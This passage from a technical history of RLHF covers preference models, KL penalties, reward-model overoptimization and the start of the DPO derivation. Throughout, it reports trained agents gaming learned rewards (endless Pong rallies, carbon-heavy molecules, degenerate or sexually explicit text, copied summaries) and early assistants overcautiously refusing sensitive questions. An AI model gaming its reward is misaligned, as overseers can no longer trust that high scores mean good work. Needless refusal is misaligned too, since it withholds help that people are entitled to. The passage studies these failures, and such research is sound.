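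Jaques and colleagues ran a listening test on Amazon Mechanical Turk that could have settled this, but they left out the rules-only model. In 192 ratings of pairs of melodies, listeners clearly preferred all three tested versions to the original network. One of the three lacked the entropy part of the KL term, so that term only rewarded it for choosing notes to which the frozen network gave high probability. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best version with the full penalty. The test therefore supports combining rules with learned data, but not the KL divergence in particular.

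A second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, showed that a KL penalty does little to discourage a bad answer that the frozen network already produces often. Jaques and colleagues rewarded valid strings and several properties useful in a drug. When they noticed that the model could exploit this reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbons, they added further penalties by hand. The final model wrote valid molecules 36% of the time, up from 30%, but the molecules tended to be simple and full of carbon, and the average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was already very common in the frozen network's output, so writing more of it increased the KL divergence only slightly.

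### Video clips and chess ratings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the logistic loss to deep reinforcement learning. Its agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the true score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the pair was dropped.

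A neural network $\hat r$ assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and Christiano and colleagues fitted it by assuming that

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big),$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a clip's total reward as its score. There was no KL penalty to a reference policy, since the agents started from random behavior and had nothing worth preserving.

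The method needed little human effort. People made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, spending 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison. On the robotics tasks, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and in Q\*bert the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They released the reward predictor and labeling interface as open-source software, described in OpenAI's *gathering human feedback*.

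Christiano and colleagues justified the logistic formula by analogy with chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other, and the difference in reward between two clips would likewise predict how likely a person is to pick one over the other. They also cited Bradley and Terry, and the choice rule that Luce had derived from his axiom. The analogy explains what the scores mean, but doesn't show that people judge clips this way. They did not report how often contractors chose each clip at different reward gaps, and later researchers had to test the model on people.

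Adding up the rewards also assumes that the contractor doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and said that discounting would also have been reasonable. Having the network supply a reward for each moment was practical because it let them train the agent with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The instructions for contractors fit the model less well. For two of the robots, contractors were told to choose the clip in which the robot moved farther to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its center was higher. Tversky had used this kind of rule to explain cyclic preferences. Suppose a contractor treats distances within 30 centimeters as tied. The robot moves 1.0 meter in clip A, 1.2 meters in clip B and 1.4 meters in clip C, and its center is highest in A and lowest in C. The contractor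 prefers A to B and B to C for height, but C to A for distance. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Such triples may have been rare, and the robots did learn to walk, so the conflict evidently did no great harm.

### The 10% error term

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley-Terry model. They assumed that 10% of the time the contractor answers at random, which replaces the predicted probability $\hat P$ with

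$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

They modified the logistic model because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In the plain model, the chance of an error shrinks toward zero as the gap in reward between the two clips grows. With a gap of 5, the plain model predicts that the contractor picks the better clip 99.3% of the time, and the modified one predicts 94.4%. The modified prediction never passes 95%, however large the gap.

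The error term matters most when a label is wrong. If a contractor presses the wrong key on a pair with a gap of 5, the pair adds 5.0 to the loss under the plain model and pushes the two scores together with a force of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Under the modified model, it adds 2.9 and the force is only 0.11. The error term reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the scores, because these are probably mistakes under the modified model. It makes little difference for close pairs. At a gap of 1, the prediction changes from 73% to 71%.

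Christiano and colleagues wrote that early experiments had found this and two other modifications helpful, and that a later part of the paper analyzed them. That part reports six ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time:

- choosing pairs at random, instead of those on which several reward networks disagreed most;
- training one reward network instead of several;
- collecting all the comparisons at the start of training;
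- removing one form of regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its small dataset too closely;
- comparing single moments instead of clips, in the robotics tasks only;
- fitting the reward to true scores instead of comparisons.

None of the ablations changes the error rate or the logistic curve. The early experiments may well have justified the error term, but the paper doesn't report their results. Testing the curve would have required only a different formula and the same labels. But the aim was to show that human feedback could work at this scale, and the ablations covered parts of the system that could easily have made it fail.

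Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the same error term in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and found that their human annotators mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Under that term, annotators answer at random 10% of the time and so pick the wrong clip in 5% of cases, which is plausible but at the low end of the measured range. They also added mistakes to simulated labels at various rates. Mistakes at the human rate had only a minor effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. These experiments did not vary the error rate assumed in the model.

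### Training on a labeler that never errs

In all six ablations and many of the main experiments, a program supplied the labels instead of people. It always chose the clip with the higher total true reward, or declared a tie if the totals were equal. The assumption that 10% of answers are random was therefore false for these labels. The logistic curve was also wrong for them, because it gives nearly even odds when two clips have nearly equal rewards, while the program picked the slightly better clip every time.

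The Bradley-Terry model infers how far apart two options are from disagreement between labels. A labeler of this kind removes that disagreement, so a single comparison reveals only which option ranks higher. Ibarz and colleagues noted that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and that the network can learn the difference only from other pairs that connect the two. They saw this in the game Seaquest, where the labels did not convey how much more valuable it was to bring all the divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

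Agents trained on these labels nevertheless did well. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robotics agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behavior that usually leads to success. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward network's loss was more than four times the lowest achievable value. The network couldn't distinguish clips that differed by a single point, but it learned to recognize important events such as crashes, and the agents outplayed the human demonstrator. So a poor fit to the labels can still produce a good policy, at least where the policy needs only a rough ranking of events. This makes the choice of curve look less important for such tasks, and it also makes the agents' success weak evidence that the logistic curve was right.

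An agent's success doesn't show that the learned reward was right. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures with a simulated running robot. Training the original agent longer between rounds of labeling made it run better, but made new agents trained from scratch on its reward run worse. The simulated labels came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so a wrong noise model can't explain the failures.

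In 2017 and 2018, the main defense against overoptimization in this line of work was to keep collecting new labels during training. The KL penalty played no part in this defense. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. If labels are collected during training, annotators can mark down such behavior as soon as it appears.

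### Comparisons or ratings?

People can also rate each clip or text separately. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. They also tested how the choice affected learning by treating each clip's true total reward as a perfect rating and training the network to predict it with the least squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, and the researchers suggested this was because the size of the rewards varied so much that it was hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, the two methods performed clearly differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

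For machine translation, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion, that ratings were more reliable than comparisons. Sixteen people rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. The two groups were about equally consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Correcting for raters who were generally strict or lenient, which isn't possible with comparisons, raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Removing the less reliable people from both groups raised it to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons.

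They then trained one reward model on the ratings, with a squared-error loss, and another on the comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Reinforcement learning with the ratings model raised the translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1. With the comparison model, the score reached 27.8. This shows that comparisons weren't obviously better for text in 2018. But the difference is small, the datasets were tiny, and BLEU is an automatic stand-in for quality, so the result doesn't establish which kind of feedback works better for other tasks.

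In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10, then switched to comparisons, mostly because ratings made it harder to manage labelers. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Labelers also shifted their standards as the model improved. Ziegler and colleagues added that comparisons had been almost as useful as numerical scores in artificial tasks, which suggests they expected to lose a little information in exchange for better data. These are sensible reasons to collect comparisons, but the paper has no figures from the rating experiments.

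*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) repeats the alphas of 0.51 and 0.39 and criticizes this line of work for not evaluating how reliable its comparisons were. That is a little unfair to Ziegler and colleagues, who did publish agreement rates, although they had no corresponding rates for ratings.

All of this evidence concerns what to ask people. A researcher who prefers comparisons still has to choose a formula for them, and could fit Thurstone's normal curve or a hinge loss to the same labels, but none of these experiments tried either. Each experiment that tested comparisons against scores also changed the loss function, so even a clear win for comparisons could not have shown that the logistic curve was responsible.

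### Four answers at a time

Ziegler and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, that had 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue passages from books in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The loss for each choice was

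$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}},$$

where $y_b$ is the chosen response. This is Luce's formula for a menu of four. Debreu's objection applies more directly here than it does to pairs, because four samples from one model for the same prompt can easily include near-duplicates that split the vote. Ziegler and colleagues reported no comparison with pairwise labels.

The paper dropped the 10% error term without comment. One possible defense is that responses sampled from the same model are often similar in quality, and the term changes little when scores are close. However, these labelers disagreed a great deal. Two labelers picked the same response 38% of the time for positive style and 46% for Reddit summaries, where random choice would give 25%. Two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time on both tasks.

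The formula can represent disagreement by giving the responses similar scores. If every labeler picked the same one of four responses 56% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the other three, two labelers would agree 38% of the time. The formula can't represent a small, constant rate of careless mistakes on easy cases, which is why the 2017 work included an error term. Nobody reported whether the term would have helped with text. A later open-source library, `imitation`, includes it as an optional noise setting.

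Ziegler and colleagues called the evaluation of a summary "both subjective and multidimensional", since a labeler may have to choose between an ungrammatical summary and one that leaves out an important point. They suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it. But they treated the difficulty of judging summaries mainly as a problem of getting consistent labels, and the reward model still gave each summary a single score.

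### Three jobs for one penalty

In the reinforcement learning step, Ziegler and colleagues followed Jaques and colleagues in adding a KL penalty, and gave it three purposes. It was meant to act as an entropy bonus, which keeps the outputs varied, and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks it was also part of the task, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

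To show what happened without the KL penalty, the researchers trained a language model using a classifier that scored how positive a text sounded, in place of human judgment. In the results they printed for three prompts, one continuation began with a stray exclamation mark and then "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", and the others were similar. The classifier rated this output as 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding an entropy bonus, still without the KL penalty, made the text slightly more varied, but it remained gibberish and scored equally high.

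This experiment is the best evidence for the penalty from the period. It changes one component while keeping the reward fixed, and it rules out the idea that the penalty works only by keeping outputs varied. But the classifier scored only style, so without the penalty nothing in the objective rewarded coherent text. The experiment shows that a reward for style alone needs to be combined with something that preserves fluency. It is weaker evidence about a reward model trained on judgments of overall quality, and it doesn't compare the penalty with other ways of limiting drift, such as stopping training earlier.

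A bug accidentally provided a second test. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also changed the sign of the KL penalty so that the model was still pulled toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The penalty kept the text fluent but did nothing to ensure that the reward was correct.

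Choosing β was awkward. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a simple controller adjust β after each step:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\Big(1 + \frac{e}{10}\Big), \qquad e = \max\Big(-0.2,\ \min\Big(0.2,\ \frac{D}{T} - 1\Big)\Big),$$

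where $D$ is the current KL divergence, $T$ is the target and $e$ is the relative error, which can't go beyond 0.2 in either direction.

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 11, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If it has drifted to 15, the error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, and β rises by 2%. After 35 steps at that rate, β has doubled. When the policy has drifted less than the target, β falls and the policy can drift further.

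With the controller, the developer decides how much drift to allow rather than how much reward to subtract per nat, and the controller adjusts β to enforce that limit. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for positive style and 6 for descriptive style. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so 10 nats means that the policy made its chosen tokens about 1.5 times as likely as the original model did, on average. For summaries they used fixed values of β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had also rescaled the reward so that its standard deviation was 1 on the original model's outputs. At β = 0.1, each nat of drift therefore reduced the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of the odds the logistic model had assigned to a one-point difference in reward.

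They gave no experimental reason for either the targets or the fixed values. For the artificial reward, they plotted how the score rose as they allowed more drift, and found that the text became less natural. They also used the exact formula for the best policy to estimate the highest possible score at each amount of drift. After 2 million training samples, their policies still scored well below this maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

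In the style task, real labelers preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They also preferred its Reddit summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time, but the model had learned to copy. Its sentences came straight from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. The KL penalty did not prevent this copying, because the original model already copied sentences some of the time.

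## How the recipe became standard for language models, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic turned RLHF from an experiment on short texts into the usual way to train an assistant. They kept the logistic loss, the single score and the KL penalty, mostly because earlier work had succeeded with them. Their papers also report a few tests of the individual parts, some of them in appendices, and these support some parts better than others.

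### Success of the whole

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries 61% of the time over those written by the posts' authors. A model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but it won about 65% of the time even after a correction for length.

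Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to instructions that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, and called the result InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters.

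Each team took its method from earlier work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they followed work from 2019 and 2020, and Bai and colleagues wrote that they followed the approach of Stiennon and colleagues. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used AI feedback to make assistants less harmful, Anthropic's researchers trained their initial helpful models by "the same process" as in their previous paper.

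The researchers had good reason not to repeat the whole project to vary one formula, since reinforcement learning for the larger summarization model took about 320 GPU-days and the labels took thousands of hours. But the main results compare models that went through the whole recipe with models that did not. Stiennon and colleagues had also made other changes since 2019, including using larger models, collecting labels in big batches and training their labelers closely. They could not afford to spend as much on human-written summaries for the imitation model. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra human labor, and it doesn't show whether the shape of the link function mattered.

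### From four options to two

In 2019, labelers had picked the best of four responses. Stiennon and colleagues instead showed labelers two summaries and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The researchers did not explain the change from four options to two, though using two keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote.

The researchers used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the direction of each choice, so a labeler who was almost certain had the same effect on the reward model as one who was nearly undecided. Most pairs also went to a single labeler, so the model usually had to infer how close two summaries were from patterns across the whole dataset rather than from disagreement over that pair. The researchers used the confidence ratings to select reliable pairs for validation. They also found that low-confidence pairs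 carried useful information, since removing them from the training data made the reward model less accurate.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which was a faster way to collect comparisons. They then split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 from a ranking of four and 36 from a ranking of nine, and minimized

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

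where $K$ is the number of responses. The division gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses it had.

Pairs from the same ranking share many responses. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. Training on all the pairs for a prompt together solved this, and the reward model had to process each response only once.

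The Bradley-Terry likelihood nevertheless treats the 36 pairs as 36 separate judgments. If three responses had equal scores and a labeler judged each pair by an independent coin toss, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time. A ranking never contains a cycle, so a dataset built from rankings can't show whether a labeler's preferences are cyclic, however many pairs it holds. The scores can still be right if labelers pick the best response by Luce's formula, then the best of the rest, and so on, because each pair taken alone then follows the Bradley-Terry model.

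### A check of the logistic curve

Bai and colleagues tested the model's predictions against people's choices, which few others had done. They held back part of their data, grouped the pairs of responses by the difference in score, and compared the logistic formula's predictions with how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response.

A reward model trained and tested only on judgments of helpfulness matched the curve very well. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning the higher-scoring response won a little more often than the curve predicted.

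The match is real evidence, since the check could have failed. An overfitted reward model, for example, would have been too confident on new pairs. But the match doesn't show that the logistic curve fits better than the alternatives. Thurstone's normal curve is very similar, and a network can stretch or compress its scores during training, so a model fitted with that curve would probably have passed a similar test. The check also averages over many pairs, which can hide errors. Suppose half the pairs with a score difference of 1 are really 60–40 choices and the other half are 86–14. The average is 73%, as predicted, although the model is wrong about every pair. The average could also hide cyclic preferences and lasting disagreements between groups of annotators.

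Bai and colleagues found the score less reliable as a reward. Reward models became less calibrated and less robust at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the policy. When crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different points in training, its Elo ratings did not rise as the reward model predicted. The researchers therefore limited their calibration claim to responses like those in the training data.

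### One score for several aims

The link function defines what a difference in scores means, but not what to maximize. Bai and colleagues used the score itself as the reward. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so except that earlier work had, and for simplicity they did not explore alternatives. In a footnote, they suggested that penalizing bad behavior more strongly might be better.

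Whether training uses the raw score or the probability of winning can change which policy it favors. Suppose one policy always scores one point above a fixed baseline answer and so wins 73% of comparisons. Another scores three points above the baseline half the time and half a point below it otherwise. The second policy averages 1.25 points above the baseline, so training on the raw score favors it. But it wins only about 67% of comparisons, so training on the probability of winning would favor the first.

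The single score also had to combine several aims. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers a list of qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told them there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one off against another. For evaluation, they also collected separate ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence. The models trained on the single score beat the imitation models on all three, so combining the aims seems to have done little damage for summaries.

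The aims conflict more in a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those mattered most to the team. The reward model could learn only the priorities used in training. The researchers left the harder design decisions this raised to future work.

Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgments did worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgments, and vice versa. Larger models trained on both learned to predict both well, which supports using a single score. But many of the early policies trained on that score gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness, since refusals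 are easy to learn and score well, while helpfulness still had room to improve.

They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning step, so the mix of prompts set the balance between the two aims. The single score may not have been the main cause of the problem. In conversations designed to provoke harm, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. A reward with two components, trained on the same data, would have had the same gap.

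### What happens as the policy drifts

The evidence for limiting drift was stronger. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The policy drifted 3.8 nats from its starting point at β = 0.10 and 19 nats at β = 0.05. As drift increased, labelers at first liked the summaries more and then less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A policy that had drifted about 250 nats wrote long, low-quality summaries full of quirks, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

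This experiment showed overoptimization with human judges and a reward model meant to capture overall quality, whereas the 2019 test used a classifier that scored only positive tone. Stiennon and colleagues kept the KL penalty for two of its 2019 purposes, which were to keep outputs varied and to keep them close to the reward model's training data. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05 in their main runs.

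Distance alone doesn't explain the decline, however. The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the starting model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, and the resulting divergence is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Choosing the best of 512 summaries therefore produces a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats from the starting model. When best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries about equally good, but the policy trained by reinforcement learning had drifted further from that model. Some of that drift evidently had no effect on quality.

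Bai and colleagues found a regularity in how the reward grows. For much of training, the increase in the reward model's score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained this with a series expansion. If training changes the probability of each response $y$ by a small amount $\delta(y)$, then

$$\Delta \text{reward} = \sum_y \delta(y)\, r(y), \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

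Doubling every change doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence. If a one-point gain in reward requires 4 nats of divergence, a two-point gain requires 16.

The expansion holds only for small changes, and a drift of tens of nats may not be small. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the square root without assuming a small change. Their model treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. A policy within $K$ nats of the starting model can then gain at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ on average, which is two standard deviations at two nats and four at eight.

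Bai and colleagues included a KL penalty because others had, but set its coefficient to 0.001. Their policies typically drifted less than 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they remarked that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They relied more on fresh data to limit overoptimization. About once a week, they collected new comparisons on responses from their latest assistants, then retrained the reward model and the policy. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant whose training data included these newer comparisons.

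### The InstructGPT sweep

The most direct test of the KL penalty with human judges is in an appendix to the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different KL coefficients and had labelers rate the responses from 1 to 7. Coefficients of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

In this setting, people judged the answers produced with a moderate penalty to be better than those produced with none. No one had shown as much for the logistic loss or the single score. The sweep also shows that a penalty can be too strong. At a coefficient of 2, each nat of drift subtracted two points from the reward.

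The result is narrower than a general case for KL penalties. The sweep varied the coefficient but did not compare the penalty with other ways to limit drift, such as stopping earlier. A policy trained without a penalty might have been good halfway through the run and poor at the end. All the policies in the sweep also had a second restraint, a term that kept training them on ordinary pretraining text. To the usual penalized reward, the researchers added

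$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where γ sets the weight of the term.

Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining term because the KL penalty had not preserved the original model's abilities, as people often expect it to. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when its prompt included worked examples. After RLHF, the score was 52.0 with the KL penalty alone and 69.9 with the pretraining term added. Labelers liked the model's answers about as much with the term as without it. Scores on some other tests, including French-to-English translation, followed a similar pattern.

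The researchers then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model without that term, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The drops in test scores remained, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, so it does little to directly constrain how the policy handles other kinds of text.

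### A model in place of human judges

Measuring overoptimization in detail is expensive because it requires many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labelers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

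The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas described the curves well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. In both formulas $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ how strongly overoptimization sets in. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 after 20 nats of drift and is back where it started after 148.

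Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Reinforcement learning again used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A limit of 10 nats might therefore restrict one method much more than another, so the researchers advised against using KL to compare different methods.

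They also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same distance from the starting model, penalized runs did not have higher gold scores, as they should have if the penalty steered the policy toward better responses. All the runs followed the same curve, and the penalty only made them stop earlier on it, much as ending the training early would have done. Penalized policies did score higher on the proxy at a given distance, but this only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

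This is compatible with the InstructGPT sweep. If every run lasts equally long, those without a penalty may pass the peak in true quality and end up worse, in which case a penalty will help. A developer who can measure true quality during training could instead stop at the peak. In practice that measurement is expensive, which is a reason to use a penalty for convenience. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

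Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without a penalty were still restrained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This also slowed the drift from the starting model, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

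The design also assumes the other two defaults. The gold model gives each response one number, so its preferences can't form cycles or reflect a divided population. Its labels contain no errors, so it was wrong to fit the proxies to them with a logistic curve, as it had been with the simulated labels in the Atari experiments. The study measures how a learned score departs from another score, and the learned score may depart further from what people want.

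Later work has kept the general picture and added detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data, but the newer study found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional KL divergence.

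Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with best-of-N sampling and by directly reweighting the starting model's responses, so their results don't settle whether reinforcement learning needs an explicit penalty. They call a limit on divergence the "consensus recipe", although by 2026 some developers of reasoning models had dropped the penalty. They used the Bradley-Terry model in their experiments with noisy labels because, they say, it is standard in RLHF.

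### A justification after the fact

By 2022 the KL penalty had been part of language model training for several years, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that its motivation "is not widely understood". They offered a more principled motivation based on Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence to get a posterior. They proposed treating the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward, $e^{r/\beta}$, as the evidence. The posterior is then $\pi^{*}$, the best policy under a KL penalty.

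To see why, write out the KL term and combine it with the reward under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta \log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference. The mathematics was already known in the literature on control as inference, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes when it repeats the proof.

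Korbak and colleagues used the equivalence to argue that the penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward model. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. A language model that always gave one answer would lose its variety and its ability to express uncertainty. They also argued that reinforcement learning without a KL term tends to degrade language models, while other methods that move a model toward a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They attributed RLHF's success to the divergence.

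The point about the ideal policy is correct, but training usually stops long before reaching it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained without a penalty improved for a good while before they declined. The argument also assumes that developers want a varied distribution of answers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that for tasks such as translation, someone might care only about the best output, though they thought a full distribution had benefits there too.

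The Bayesian view also gives little guidance on the size of β, as Korbak and colleagues conceded. If the evidence for a response is its Bradley-Terry strength, $e^{r}$, an ordinary update corresponds to β = 1. InstructGPT's value of 0.02 raises that strength to the 50th power, as if the same evidence were counted 50 times, and Anthropic's 0.001 raises it to the 1,000th. The labs had found their values by trial, or had made the penalty so small that the exact value hardly mattered.

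## Direct preference optimization and its successors, 2023–2026

The 2022 recipe worked, but it was cumbersome because it needed both a reward model and a reinforcement learning run. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) skipped both steps by training the policy directly on preference pairs. They derived the single loss function of their method, DPO, from the logistic model and the KL penalty together. The DPO formula therefore assumes both, whereas a developer using RLHF can change either one independently.

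### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Normally one uses this formula to find the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

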